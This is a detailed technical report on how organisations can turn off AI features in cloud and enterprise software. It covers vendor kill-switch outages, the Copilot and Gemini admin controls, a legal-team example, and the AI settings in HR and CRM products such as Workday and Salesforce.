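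If the server checks the setting, the app's stale copy can still leave a useless button on the screen for a day, but the server rejects the click. All these figures assume that every refresh succeeds. If a server stops receiving updates, as some did after LaunchDarkly's July outage, the delay can last until someone notices. Queued jobs can also extend the delay if the software checks the setting only when a job joins the queue.

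### Failures at Google, Cloudflare and Knight Capital

Vendors also have emergency switches, and several companies have published detailed accounts of what happened when they needed one. These incidents involved the same kinds of flags, caches and central checks that are used when a customer turns off an AI assistant, although none of them began that way.

Google's Service Control system checks requests to its cloud services, for example to see whether a customer is within its quota. On 29 May 2025, Google added new code to Service Control. The code caused no problems as Google released it region by region, because no policy yet existed that would make it run. On 12 June, at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, a policy with blank fields entered the system. Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds, and Service Control began crashing in every region. Google's full incident report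 is reproduced in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from Ventrata, an affected customer.

Google had prepared an emergency switch, which it calls a red button, for this code. Its engineers found the cause within 10 minutes. The button was ready to roll out after about 25 minutes and fully rolled out within 40. Most regions then began to recover, but in us-central1, one of the largest, the restarting servers overloaded a database, and full recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Google (2025) listed Gmail, Docs, Meet and an interface for calling its Gemini models among the affected products.

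According to Google's report, the new code didn't handle errors properly and had no feature flag. With a flag, Google would have turned the code on for its internal projects first, and it believes it would have found the fault before customers did. The red button worked, but it could only limit the damage because the new code was already active everywhere. Google has since promised to put every change to its critical programs behind a flag that is off by default.

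Flags can also cause outages. Less than a month earlier, a configuration change at Google had turned one off by mistake, and Google Cloud (2025) reported 8 hours and 42 minutes of trouble creating and ending virtual machines.

Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 began with a machine-learning model that scores every request for how likely it is to come from a bot. Customers use the scores to block unwanted visitors. The model reads a file listing the traits to consider, and Cloudflare replaces that file every few minutes. A change to database permissions filled the file with duplicates (Cloudflare, 2025). The model normally used about 60 traits, and the software had room for 200. When a file arrived with more than 200, the software crashed, and visitors to customers' websites got error pages.

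Cloudflare's network began to fail at about 11:20 UTC. Engineers had restored most traffic by 14:30, after putting back an older file, and everything was working by 17:06. (Cloudflare's later plan puts the outage at about 2 hours and 10 minutes, which doesn't match that timeline.) Customers on an older version of the software saw no error pages, but the software failed to generate proper bot scores and gave every request a zero. Customers who blocked suspected bots would have turned away large numbers of real people, because their rules treated a zero as a sign of a bot. A vendor that turns off a scoring model has to make sure that other software doesn't mistake a missing score for a real one.

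Cloudflare listed more global kill switches among its remedies. Seventeen days later, on 5 December, it caused another outage by using an existing kill switch. Its engineers were changing its firewall to protect customers from a newly published vulnerability when they noticed an internal testing tool didn't support the change. Nobody needed the tool at the time, so they turned it off with the kill switch for firewall rules.

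According to Cloudflare (2025), the engineers followed their standard procedure, and the switch had worked several times before. But they had never used it on a rule of the type "execute", which runs a further set of rules. The switch correctly skipped the rule, but later code tried to read the results of the further set, which didn't exist, and failed. Cloudflare's configuration system had spread the change across the network within about a minute. For roughly 25 minutes, the failure affected customers accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) points out that a system meant to improve reliability caused the outage, during protective work that customers would want.

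The faulty line had been in the code for many years, but it did no harm while the rule ran, so ordinary use could not have revealed it. Any AI feature that has been on since its release could be masking a similar fault. The rest of the program may depend on the feature's output, and the first customer to turn it off may be the first person to test the program without it.

Old code can also come back on. In 2012 Knight Capital, a US stockbroking firm, lost more than $460 million after reusing a flag. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings, sets out the facts. Knight's order-routing software contained a function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005 its programmers moved the code that signalled to Power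 Peg when an order was complete, and they didn't retest the function.

In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a stock exchange programme on its eight servers. The new code reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg, an old function that Knight meant to delete at the same time. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. When trading opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market because its check for when to stop no longer worked. From 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes.

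Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by returning the seven healthy servers to the previous version of the code, but that version contained the fault. Power Peg was still on those servers, and incoming orders still carried the flag, so all seven started to do what the eighth was doing. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled", but staff generally didn't review such messages, and nobody acted on these. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the case, which SEC (2013) described as its first under a rule on brokers' access to markets.

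Knight had not used Power Peg for nine years, but it had turned the feature off only by no longer setting the flag. A vendor that retires an AI feature in the same way leaves working code on its servers, and a later programmer may reuse the flag without knowing that it turns on the old code.

### What a sound switch needs

An off switch for an AI feature should work on the server, in front of the model, on every route to it. But when all requests pass through one check, a fault in that check can stop them all, as Google's outage showed. Google's answer is to make Service Control fail open, so that requests still go through when a check breaks. That may be right for a quota, but if the broken check enforced a customer's decision to turn AI off, failing open would run the AI against the customer's wishes.

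By spring 2026, Cloudflare had changed its own systems to keep using the last good configuration when a new one is unreadable, which it calls "fail stale", and to fail open or closed only if no earlier version is available. This order is more suitable for an AI feature because it would preserve a customer's "off" setting through most outages. If no earlier setting survives, the feature should stay off, unless stopping it would be more dangerous than running it. "Fail open" can have opposite effects on AI in different products. When Cloudflare's bot detection fails open, traffic passes without a score and the AI is skipped, whereas a LaunchDarkly feature that fails open stays on. Asking the vendor whether inference continues is clearer than asking whether the feature fails open.

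The vendor should also test the off state as thoroughly as the on state for each type of function the switch covers, since Cloudflare's switch had worked well until it was applied to a new type of rule. These tests have to include any component that reads the AI's output. Once a feature is permanently retired, the vendor should delete its code and never reuse its flag for another purpose.

The delay should be short, but it is more important that the vendor know and publish it. Applying changes quickly can also be dangerous. Both Cloudflare outages spread in seconds because its configuration changes skipped the gradual release that its software gets. Cloudflare now releases most internal configuration changes in stages and reverses them automatically if errors rise. Doing the same with customers' off switches would make them safer but slower. Since turning off AI affects only one tenant, it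 seems reasonable to apply that change at once and use staged release for changes that affect everybody.

Finally, people have to be able to reach the switch when other systems are failing. During the November outage, many Cloudflare customers couldn't log in to the dashboard to change their settings, because the login page used a Cloudflare product that was down. Google couldn't post its first public notice until about an hour after its crashes began, because its status page depended on the failing systems. On 20 October 2025, a failure at Amazon's cloud service left many LaunchDarkly customers unable to log in or change flags through its API. According to LaunchDarkly, an internal change meant to reduce the load then set off a second failure, in which about 99% of server connections worldwide returned errors.

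Cloudflare then built backup access to 18 key services, and in April 2026 more than 200 of its staff practised using it. The previous November, customers already logged in to Cloudflare or holding an API token, a stored credential for programs, didn't need the broken login page. An administrator who may have to stop an AI feature in an emergency should find out whether the vendor offers a second way in, and try it beforehand.

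## Turning off AI in Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace

Microsoft 365 has no single switch for all its AI features, so an administrator has to combine several controls, each of which covers only some programs. Google Workspace has fewer controls, and the ones available depend on the customer's edition. Both companies change these controls often, so administrators should check the current documentation before relying on them.

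### Work accounts and personal accounts

Microsoft uses the Copilot name for three assistants. Microsoft Copilot is for personal accounts. Copilot Chat, which comes free with most business licences, and the paid Microsoft 365 Copilot are for work accounts managed by an employer. In April 2026, Microsoft began labelling Copilot Chat "Basic" and Microsoft 365 Copilot "Premium" (Microsoft, 2026).

Some of the advice on turning off Copilot, such as clearing the "Enable Copilot" box, applies only to personal accounts. Bereket, who had a business subscription, looked for the box in May 2026 and couldn't find it. Microsoft says clearing the box turns off Copilot in that program for everyone who uses the computer. Outlook's "Turn on Copilot" switch applies to the whole account, so turning it off on a Mac also turns it off on the user's phone. Classic Outlook for Windows has no such switch, and Microsoft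 gives no date for adding one.

With a work account, the administrator decides whether to turn off AI features. Employees who open the privacy menu in Word don't see any choices about features that analyse their content, according to Microsoft's *Connected experiences in Office*.

Employees may still be able to use Copilot on work files after their employer removes all its own Copilot licences. Microsoft explains that an employee with a personal Copilot subscription can use it to summarise a Word document opened from the company's SharePoint site. The personal subscription covers only the open document and can't search the company's other files. Administrators can block this use with Microsoft's tenant restrictions, which control whether staff can sign in to Microsoft 365 apps with a personal account.

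### What each Microsoft control stops

| Control | Accounts | What it stops | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the paid Copilot licence | Work | Premium features in chat, Teams and the Office programs | Copilot Chat (Basic), including in Outlook |
| Disabling one service plan in that licence | Work | One part of Copilot, such as chat that searches company data | The other parts |
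| Restricting the Copilot app under Integrated Apps | Work | Copilot Chat in the Copilot app, in Outlook and on the web | Places with their own controls, such as Edge and Word |
| Teams app policy | Work | The Copilot app in Teams | Copilot outside Teams |
| Teams meeting policy set to "Off" | Work | Copilot, recording and transcription, unless the organiser changes the setting | Any meeting where the organiser turns Copilot back on |
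| Edge policies | Work | Copilot Chat in the browser's sidebar, or its access to the open page | Copilot Chat on the web and in other programs |
| "Do not pin" setting | Work | The Copilot Chat shortcut in Outlook and Teams | Copilot Chat itself |
| "Enable Copilot" box | Personal | Copilot in one program on one computer | Other programs and computers, and the web and phone versions |
| Privacy setting for experiences that analyse content | Both, but the administrator decides for work accounts | Copilot in certain Office programs, along with dictation, translation and other features | Copilot Chat in the Copilot mobile app |
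| Policy to uninstall the Windows Copilot app | Personal accounts on company computers | The app, if the computer meets three conditions | The Microsoft 365 Copilot app. Users can also reinstall the Windows app. |

Administrators can turn off the paid Copilot licence's individual components, called service plans. *Exerting Control Over Individual Copilot for Microsoft 365 Components*, a 2024 post on the Office 365 IT Pros blog for administrators, lists eight. Three cover features employees see: chat that searches company data, Copilot in Teams, and Copilot in the Office programs. The other five cover background and administrative functions, such as connections to outside data and a tool for building custom assistants.

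One plan covers all the Office programs, so an administrator can't remove Copilot from Word and keep it in PowerPoint. Disabling one of the three visible plans takes effect within 15 minutes in a browser and within a few hours on the desktop. According to the blog, disabling the background plans might affect the visible features. One background plan is for the semantic index, which Microsoft says customers can't disable. Removing that plan from an employee presumably affects only that person's use of the index.

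According to Asböck (September 2026), when an administrator disables only the chat plan, the employee keeps Copilot in the Office programs and in Teams meetings, but chat falls back to a version that relies mainly on the web. Chat then labels the employee "Basic", even though they still have Premium features elsewhere. Asböck warns that this may lead to help-desk calls.

Employees still have the Basic version of Copilot after their paid licence is removed, and the programs it works in depend on the organisation's size. When Microsoft removed Copilot Chat from four Office programs in April 2026, the change applied only to organisations with more than 2,000 Microsoft 365 seats, according to SAMexpert's *Microsoft Is Removing Copilot Chat From Office Apps for Its Enterprise Customers*. SAMexpert found that threshold only in restricted notices to administrators. Employees who lost Copilot in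 those programs could still use it in Outlook, where it can read their inbox and calendar, according to Purdue University's *Microsoft removes in-app Copilot Chat features for non-licensed users*.

Administrators can remove Copilot Chat through Integrated Apps, the part of the Microsoft 365 admin center that controls which apps staff may use. They open the Copilot entry and choose which users or groups may have it. This option, which Asböck reported on 10 September 2026, works for people with or without a paid licence. Microsoft warns that a more general setting on the same page, "Let users access Microsoft apps in your tenant", doesn't turn off Copilot.

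Employees who lose access still see Chat in the Copilot app's menu, but clicking it brings up a message that Chat is unavailable. The administrator can add a link to the organisation's policy to this message. Asböck also found error messages in places where Microsoft had apparently forgotten that a program included Copilot. In organisations that haven't moved to Microsoft's newer system for managing apps, Chat may remain visible in Teams but not work.

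The pinning setting once controlled whether Chat appeared in the Copilot app's menu. It stopped doing so on 25 July 2025 for organisations based in the European Economic Area or Switzerland, and on 28 January 2026 for everyone else. "Do not pin" now removes only the shortcuts in Outlook and Teams, and employees can still open Chat at its web address. Microsoft's documentation gives these dates but also has a note that "Do not pin" works in the Copilot app. The dates are more reliable than the note because Microsoft announced the change separately, with a rollout from late January to late February 2026.

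Administrators control the Copilot app in Teams through the Teams admin center. Microsoft tells them to manage the app there even if they have chosen "Do not pin" elsewhere.

Teams meetings have a separate Copilot policy with four options. "Off" turns Copilot off by default in meetings that an employee organises, but the organiser can turn it back on for any of them. The only option organisers can't change is "On with saved transcript required", which is also the default option, according to Microsoft. An administrator can therefore use this policy to force Copilot to stay available, but not to stay off. Turning off transcription doesn't reliably stop Copilot either. If the organiser has chosen "Only during the meeting", Copilot can work from a temporary text version of the speech, which Teams doesn't save.

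*Teams now lets organizers easily shut down Copilot, Facilitator, and Recap* (Endicott, 2026) reported in July that Microsoft was simplifying these controls for organisers with a paid licence. Facilitator is an AI assistant that responds and takes notes during meetings, and Recap summarises them afterwards. A switch for turning AI on or off during a meeting came later. In an August update, Microsoft (2026) moved its release to the second half of September. Organisers and presenters need a paid licence to use the switch, and turning AI off also stops recording and transcription.

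Starting a transcript automatically turns on AI and the recap if the organisation's policies allow them, so Microsoft advises against transcription in meetings that must avoid AI. But a meeting without a transcript may still have used AI. In October 2026, Microsoft planned to release a recap that doesn't need a saved transcript. Organisers who need a firmer guarantee can use end-to-end encryption, because Copilot isn't available in meetings encrypted this way.

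Microsoft's instructions for removing Copilot Chat from its Edge browser list two policies. *HubsSidebarEnabled* disables Copilot Chat entirely, along with every other app in the sidebar. The name of the second, *EdgeMicrosoft365CopilotChatIconEnabled*, suggests that it controls the icon, so an administrator who uses it should check that it does more than hide the icon. A third policy, *EdgeEntraCopilotPageContext*, leaves Chat running but prevents it from using the web page or PDF that the employee has open.

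On 14 April 2026, Microsoft released a policy for uninstalling the Microsoft Copilot app from Windows computers. According to Microsoft's *New IT admin policy* (2026), it works only if the Microsoft 365 Copilot app is also on the computer, the user didn't install Microsoft Copilot, and nobody has opened Microsoft Copilot in the last 28 days. Users can reinstall the app afterwards.

These conditions suit Microsoft's stated purpose of leaving one Copilot app on each computer, but they make the policy a poor way to turn Copilot off, since it doesn't remove the app from people who use it. An administrator who wants both apps gone should run this policy before uninstalling Microsoft 365 Copilot, because the computer no longer qualifies afterwards. An older policy, *TurnOffWindowsCopilot*, doesn't apply to the newer Copilot app, and Microsoft may remove it in a future release.

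Windows has other AI features with their own policies. Recall saves images of the screen so that users can search for things they have seen. It is off by default on computers an organisation manages, and an administrator can remove it, which also deletes any saved images. Click to Do takes a screenshot, analyses it on the computer and suggests actions. It is on by default, and Microsoft lists the policy for disabling it as available only in preview versions of Windows.

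### Settings that remove more than Copilot

Microsoft groups many Office features under the name "connected experiences that analyze your content", and one privacy setting turns them all off. On a personal account, clearing the setting's checkbox in one program also turns these features off in the other programs the next time those programs open. For work accounts, the administrator uses a policy with a similar name.

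Someone who uses this setting to get rid of Copilot also loses text predictions, automatic image descriptions (alt text), suggested replies in Outlook, dictation, transcription, live captions, translation and PowerPoint's design suggestions. Some simpler versions still work without sending any text to Microsoft, including the basic spelling and grammar checker and, in some programs, text predictions.

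Whether these losses are a drawback depends on what the organisation means by "no AI". Dictation and automatic image descriptions also rely on machine-learning models, so a strict ban would cover them. But most organisations that object to Copilot probably don't want to take image descriptions away from blind employees. People with personal accounts can avoid these side effects by using the "Enable Copilot" box. Employers can avoid most of them by starting with licences and the Copilot app, and using the privacy policy only for whatever remains.

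Between mid-August and late September 2026, the privacy policy was due to stop restricting Copilot Chat in the Microsoft 365 Copilot app on phones (Microsoft, 2026). A separate phone policy that administrators could set through Intune, Microsoft's device-management service, was due to stop restricting it too. Microsoft described both as old controls and said the change would make Chat more consistent across devices.

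Administrators also have to choose the right way to deliver the policy. Only Cloud Policy, which Microsoft delivers over the internet, controls the web versions of Office. The desktop programs also follow Group Policy, an older system for managing Windows computers, but Cloud Policy takes priority if the two conflict. An administrator who uses only Group Policy may therefore turn off a feature in desktop Word but leave it on in the browser.

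Another policy covers "optional connected experiences". Microsoft provides these under consumer terms, without the commitments it makes for its business services, and recommends turning them off in sensitive environments. Turning them off restricts Copilot but doesn't necessarily disable it. For example, it can stop Copilot from searching the web, unless the administrator has set the separate policy for web search.

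A sensitivity label can stop Copilot from reading the contents of individual files without turning Copilot off for anyone. These labels are markings such as "Confidential" that can also carry technical restrictions. On 5 May 2026, Microsoft announced that it would extend the block on Copilot to more platforms and to every feature that analyses content in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, according to Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Extends Sensitivity Label Block for Connected Services* (2026).

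Labels have side effects too. *New Sensitivity Label Setting Prevents Transmission of Data to Microsoft Content Services*, an older Practical 365 article, reports that the restriction also disables suggested replies, text predictions, automatic labelling and policy tips. Policy tips warn employees who are about to share confidential information, so a label meant to protect a document from AI can remove a safeguard against human mistakes. Practical 365 found that the restriction worked for individual files unless a user explicitly chose to let Copilot read one.

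### Why Microsoft advises against network blocking

An administrator might instead try to block Copilot's network traffic. Microsoft doesn't recommend or support blocking it by domain, web address, IP address or network protocol, because Copilot Chat is deeply integrated with other programs. Blocking its traffic can have unpredictable results, including failures in those programs or loss of access to them.

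Microsoft has a commercial interest in keeping Copilot reachable, but its technical reason for not blocking Copilot by domain is sound. Until September 2026, Copilot Chat in Edge used an address that began with outlook.office.com, which employees also use to read their email in a browser. An administrator who blocked that whole domain would also have cut off their email.

In late September, Microsoft planned to move Copilot Chat in Edge to a different address. It warned customers who allow or block specific addresses that they might have to update their settings. If a company had blocked only the old address, Chat could have started working again after the move.

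### Gemini's switches in Google Workspace

Google lets administrators turn Gemini on or off separately in Gmail, Calendar, Meet, Chat and Workspace Studio. A sixth switch covers Drive, Docs, Sheets, Slides and several related programs. All six are on by default, according to Google. The Calendar switch seems to be a recent addition, since Google didn't include it in an earlier version of its instructions.

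These switches are available only in Enterprise Standard, Enterprise Plus, Education Plus, and education plans with the Teaching and Learning or Google AI Pro add-on. Customers on Business Starter, Business Standard or Business Plus don't have them.

Administrators can apply the switches to the whole organisation, a department or a group. A group's setting overrides the department's. If Gemini is off for the legal department but on for a pilot group that includes one of its lawyers, that lawyer may still have access.

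Each Gemini switch in Google Workspace controls where employees can use Gemini, not which data Gemini can read. Gemini in Gmail can therefore still read a Drive file when Gemini is off for Drive. To prevent this, the administrator has to turn Gemini off in every service where the employee could ask about the file.

Turning off all six switches does not turn off the Gemini app or Gemini Notebook, a research tool formerly named NotebookLM. Each has its own control. Google also has a setting that controls whether users can let AI take notes in meetings.

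The controls for Workspace Intelligence, which Google announced on 22 April 2026, cover four data sources: Gmail, Calendar, Chat, and Drive and Docs. All are on by default, and turning one off may take up to 48 hours, according to Google. With a source off, Gemini can still read a file that an employee names.

These controls are available in more editions than the six Gemini switches are, including all three Business editions. A Business Plus customer can therefore stop Gemini from searching everyone's email but can't use the switch that removes Gemini from Gmail.

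Turning off a source can also remove other features. Without Gmail as a source, employees may lose AI Overviews in email search and AI Inbox. Without Calendar, Gemini may be unable to schedule events from other programs. Google recommends leaving every source on for the best performance. It also says that features may later require sources that are optional today, so turning off the same source could disable more features next year.

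Workspace's "smart features" setting is broader. Employees who turn it off lose all of Gemini in Workspace, including Workspace Intelligence. Administrators can also turn it off, which is particularly useful for Business customers who don't have the six switches. These customers should first check what else their staff would lose.

### Example: a legal team of 40

Suppose an organisation of 2,000 people uses Microsoft 365 and has 300 paid Copilot licences. Its legal team of 40 wants no AI in its work, and 12 of them have paid licences. Everyone has a work account and a Windows laptop, and the organisation has exactly 2,000 Microsoft 365 seats. The administrator could proceed as follows:

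1. **Create two groups**, one for the 40 members of the legal team and one for the other 1,960 employees. Most of the later settings apply to groups.
2. **Remove the paid licences** from the 12 people who have them. At $30 a month each, this saves $4,320 a year, or the organisation can give the licences to other staff. All 40 now have only the Basic version.
3. **Restrict the Copilot app** under Integrated Apps to the group of 1,960. Blocking the app for everyone would also take Copilot Chat away from the 288 colleagues who still have paid licences.
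4. **Change the Teams settings** for the legal team. The administrator removes access to the Copilot app, unpins it and sets the meeting policy to "Off".
5. **Choose "Do not pin"** for the legal team, which removes any remaining shortcuts in Outlook and Teams.
6. **Turn off Copilot Chat in Edge** on the team's laptops.
7. **Remove the Windows Copilot app** with Microsoft's policy, then check each laptop, since the policy skips computers where someone has used the app recently. Tenant restrictions can stop the team from signing in to Microsoft 365 apps with personal accounts.
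8. **Test Word, Excel and PowerPoint** from one team member's account. If Copilot still works there, turn off the policy for experiences that analyse content, for the legal team only. The administrator should use Cloud Policy and make sure any Group Policy setting matches, then allow at least a day before testing again.
9. **Label confidential legal files** so that colleagues can't use Copilot to read them.

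Microsoft's instructions start with unpinning Copilot Chat, but they are mainly for removing it from people without a paid licence. Removing the 12 licences first means that nobody on the team has one. The privacy policy comes near the end because it has the most side effects. For example, it turns off dictation, which a legal team may depend on and the administrator may not need to remove.

The organisation's size makes step 8 harder to predict. Microsoft removed Copilot Chat from Word, Excel and PowerPoint only for unlicensed staff at organisations with more than 2,000 seats. This organisation has exactly 2,000, so the legal team would still have it. If the organisation bought one more seat, Microsoft might remove Copilot from those programs, and the team could have dictation back. The administrator should ask Microsoft how it counts seats before relying on this.

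Several kinds of AI processing remain after all nine steps. Microsoft's semantic index still covers the team's documents. The 288 colleagues with paid licences can use Copilot to summarise emails they receive from the lawyers and shared files that nobody has labelled. They can also use it in meetings that the lawyers attend but don't organise. The legal team could ask for end-to-end encryption in sensitive meetings, but the organisers would have to agree.

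Earlier Copilot conversations also stay in the team's mailboxes until the organisation's retention rules delete them. Lawyers may still have Click to Do on their laptops, and these steps don't stop them from opening ChatGPT in a browser. The organisation would need separate controls or a written rule for that.

If the same organisation used Google Workspace Enterprise Standard, the list would be shorter. The administrator would turn off all six Gemini switches for the legal team, then the Gemini app, Gemini Notebook and AI meeting notes. They would also check whether any lawyer belonged to another group that had Gemini turned on.

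Colleagues' use of AI would remain a problem in Google Workspace too. Workspace Intelligence can use any file shared with an employee, even if the person who shared it doesn't have Workspace Intelligence. Turning off Gemini for the lawyers therefore doesn't affect what their colleagues can ask it to read. The administrator could protect the legal team's files with Google's data loss prevention rules, which restrict how people use and share sensitive information and also control what Workspace Intelligence can read.

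## Turning off AI in HR and customer management software

HR and customer management products use AI to grade job applicants, score sales prospects and run agents. Turning these features off may not delete old scores or undo changes an agent has already made.

### Workday's two contracts

Whether the AI features in Workday's HR, payroll and finance software arrive on or off depends largely on the customer's contract. Customers on the older Main Service Agreement have to sign an addendum before they can enable certain extra features, including AI ones, according to Workday's *Enable Innovation Services Feature and AI Data Contributions for MSA Customers* (2025). Under the newer Universal Main Subscription Agreement, most AI features are available automatically, according to Workday's *Transitioning from Innovation Services Addendum (ISA) to the Universal Main Subscription Agreement*. A company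 can therefore get AI features by signing a new contract, without an administrator changing any settings.

The newer contract also turns on "data contributions", which let Workday take data from the tenant to run, train or improve its AI features. According to Workday (2026), the company shows customers a new feature on the day of its release but waits 14 days before extracting any data for it. It also gives 30 days' notice of upcoming features, but only to people the customer has set up to receive these messages. A customer that never set up any recipients could miss both periods.

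An administrator can opt out of data contribution by opening the "Data Contribution for Workday AI" report and ticking "Disallow Data Contribution" for one feature or a whole product line. Workday then stops collecting the data and deletes what it already has within 30 days (Workday, 2026). For features missing from the report, the customer has to send a support request.

This box controls the data and doesn't necessarily turn off the feature. Workday warns that the feature may work less well or stop working entirely, and refers customers to a fact sheet for each feature. An administrator who wants no inference has to read that sheet, because a degraded feature is still running. By contrast, customers of ServiceNow, which sells software for IT support and other internal services, can stop sharing data for model improvement and keep full functionality, according to Boswell, a ServiceNow employee.

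Only people with the right permission can open Workday's report. The new contract replaces the old permission with two others, so the people who used to manage AI features may be locked out until someone adds their group. It's best to fix this before the switch, since the company has only the first 14 days to opt out before extraction begins.

Some Workday features have their own controls. AI QuickTips, which gives short guidance inside the software, becomes available automatically under the new contract, but administrators can disable it on its setup page, according to Workday's *Concept* (2026). Agents stay off until an administrator registers each one, enables its skills one by one, chooses which groups may use them and clicks "Activate". Workday explains that this also activates the agent's system account. Anyone who later deactivates the agent should check that the account is also inactive.

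### Grades for job applicants

HiredScore, a recruiting product that Workday acquired, has two main AI features. Spotlight grades applicants, and Fetch searches a company's past applicants for people who might suit a new vacancy. A customer is unlikely to start using HiredScore by accident, because it has to file a support ticket with Workday to get the login details.

One setting turns off Spotlight, the grading feature, for every vacancy in the tenant. This doesn't turn off Fetch, which suggests up to eight people for each vacancy. Fetch has four separate settings, which make it run when a vacancy is approved, opened, posted internally or posted externally. Another feature, Reverse Fetch, recommends applicants for the company's other open jobs.

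Changes to these settings can take up to 30 minutes to appear, according to Workday's *Reference* (2026). They also override the existing HiredScore configuration, including custom rules and filters, so the administrator should write those down first.

Recruiters may still see old grades in Workday after Spotlight is off, because HiredScore can send grades there along with links to applicants' profiles. HiredScore also doesn't copy Workday's data retention rules, so the company has to choose a HiredScore retention policy and set a period for each country. Otherwise, it may delete an applicant from Workday and still have that person's data in HiredScore.

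Dayforce, another HR vendor, leaves its applicant grading off by default and offers it only to customers who subscribe to its Recruiting Plus package. Dayforce's *Configure the Candidate Grade Enabled Client Property* (2026) describes a single setting with "enable" and "disable" options. After enabling it, the administrator clicks "Learn from Historical Data", which starts a background job that analyzes the company's past hiring and then grades applications submitted before the feature was on.

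A short trial could therefore leave grades on months of old applications. Before starting one, an administrator should ask Dayforce whether choosing "disable" stops a job already running and whether it removes the grades. Dayforce displays who started the learning process and on what date, which helps if anyone later asks how the grading began.

For legal reasons, Dayforce doesn't display grades for applicants who live in New York City, according to Dayforce's *How Candidate Grades Are Determined* (2025). A company that doesn't want Dayforce to calculate these grades at all should ask the vendor about that directly.

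Oracle's AI rating of job applications is also off by default. Oracle's *Redwood Experience* describes one setting for the feature and another for calculating scores as applications arrive. At these three vendors, a customer has to take some step before AI grades its applicants. Workday's default-on features mostly affect applicants less, though the data contributions that are on by default can include personal data.

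### Mobley v. Workday and the list of customers

A US lawsuit shows how hard it can be to find out later which employers had such a feature turned on. Derek Mobley, a job applicant over 40, sued Workday in February 2023, alleging that its screening software discriminated against him. The age claim became a collective action, a lawsuit that other affected people can choose to join. The court then needed a way to identify whose applications the AI had processed.

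Workday argued that its customers were free to "enable, disable, use, or ignore" its recruiting features, according to a 16 May order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025). The marketing news site PPC Land reported that Workday also argued that HiredScore was a separate product. In July, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the collective should include people whom HiredScore's AI features had scored, sorted, ranked or screened. She ordered Workday to list the customers that had enabled those features, even though Workday had bought HiredScore after Mobley first sued, the trade publication HR Dive reported.

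The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Tentative Ruling* (2025), dated 26 August, explained how the list would work. Workday was concerned about revealing its customers' names, so applicants would enter the names of the employers they had applied to through Workday. An outside administrator would compare their answers with Workday's confidential list of employers that had enabled Spotlight, Fetch or an older feature called Candidate Skills Match since 24 September 2020. Workday also had to supply common misspellings and abbreviations of the employers' names.

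People whose employer was on the list could join. Their lawyers would then have to get records from the employers to find out whether the AI had recommended each person, and the plaintiffs would have to prove that it hadn't.

Lin said the court would decide any dispute between the two sides over whether an employer had enabled a feature. If Workday's list turned out to be incomplete, the company would have to pay for the administrator to check the rejected applicants again.

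The procedure reflects who holds which evidence. Applicants know where they applied but not whether AI graded them. Workday can list the customers that enabled a feature, though the list may be incomplete. Employers have the records of what happened to each applicant. An employer that turned Spotlight off in 2023 would need dated evidence of the change. Since the court looked back almost five years, employers have good reason to keep that evidence for at least that long.

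The ruling was tentative, and Lin remained open to objections. The court had not decided the facts of the case when SocialTalent, which sells training for recruiters, discussed the order for the customer list in *Mobley v. Workday Is a Warning About Opaque AI, Not AI Itself*. SocialTalent warned against treating the case as a verdict on any product. The order shows that enabling a feature can have legal consequences, but it does not show that the feature discriminated against anyone.

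### Salesforce's separate controls

In customer management software, a company may have to turn off predictive scores, generative features and agents separately. Salesforce uses the name Einstein for many of its AI features, but no single switch turns them all off.

Salesforce's predictive Einstein features include lead scoring, opportunity scoring and sales forecasting. A lead is a possible customer and an opportunity is a possible sale, and Einstein scores each from 1 to 99. Administrators enable these features one by one, according to Salesforce's *Set Up Sales Cloud Einstein* (2023), so turning off one score leaves the other running. Salesforce's *OpportunityScoreSettings* lists opportunity scoring as off by default. Developers can also change that setting by deploying a file to the tenant. They may accidentally turn scoring back on if they later deploy an old copy with the value set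 to "true".

Setting up Salesforce's predictive features creates special accounts that Salesforce uses to read the customer's data. Depending on the features chosen, these accounts can have full access to leads, opportunities, contacts and other records, though Salesforce says they don't change any data. An administrator who turns off the last predictive feature should check whether the accounts still exist. Changing the accounts before then could interfere with the features that are still on.

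Other traces can last for years. One administrator tried to delete unused custom fields and got an error message that an "AI Application" named EinsteinLeadScoring referred to them. The company didn't use any Einstein features, but a previous administrator might have tested them.

For generative features, an administrator uses a switch called "Turn on Einstein", which Salesforce requires before anyone sets up agents (Salesforce's *Set Up Einstein Generative AI and Agentforce*). The switch is for generative AI, so turning it off may not stop lead scoring. Agents probably need the switch to stay on, but it is safer to deactivate each one first with the `agent deactivate` command than to assume that turning off the switch will stop them.

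Turning off scoring may also leave old scores behind, as it does in HubSpot. After turning off scoring in Salesforce, an administrator should open a few old records to see whether the scores are still there, and check for business rules that rely on them. Turning off the AI is also unlikely to remove a summary that a salesperson has pasted into a customer's record, because the pasted summary is ordinary text.

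### Microsoft's sales features in Office

Sales in Microsoft 365 Copilot brings customer records into Outlook and Teams. Some of its features run in Microsoft 365 itself, separately from the Outlook add-in and the Teams app, and Microsoft turns these on by default. One draws users' attention to the sales features by adding a banner to a limited number of emails each day that involve people outside the company.

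A tenant administrator can turn these features off in the Microsoft 365 admin center by opening the "Services" tab under "Org settings" and clearing "Allow users to see Sales in Microsoft 365 Copilot content in Microsoft 365 apps". Someone who manages only the company's customer database may not have access to that page and would then have to ask a colleague in IT.

New emails then arrive without the banner, but Microsoft doesn't remove banners from emails already in users' inboxes, so a leftover banner isn't evidence that the setting failed. To test the setting, the administrator can send several new emails from an outside address and see whether any gets a banner. The administrator also has to deal with the add-in and the Teams app, which are separate.

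The table summarises what can remain after someone turns off the main features covered so far.

| Feature | Default | What turns it off | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workday data contributions | On under the newer contract | "Disallow Data Contribution" | The AI feature itself, and past data for up to 30 days |
| HiredScore grading | Requires set-up | Tenant-wide grading setting | Fetch, and grades already sent to Workday |
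| Dayforce grading | Off | "Candidate Grade Enabled" setting | Possibly grades on old applications |
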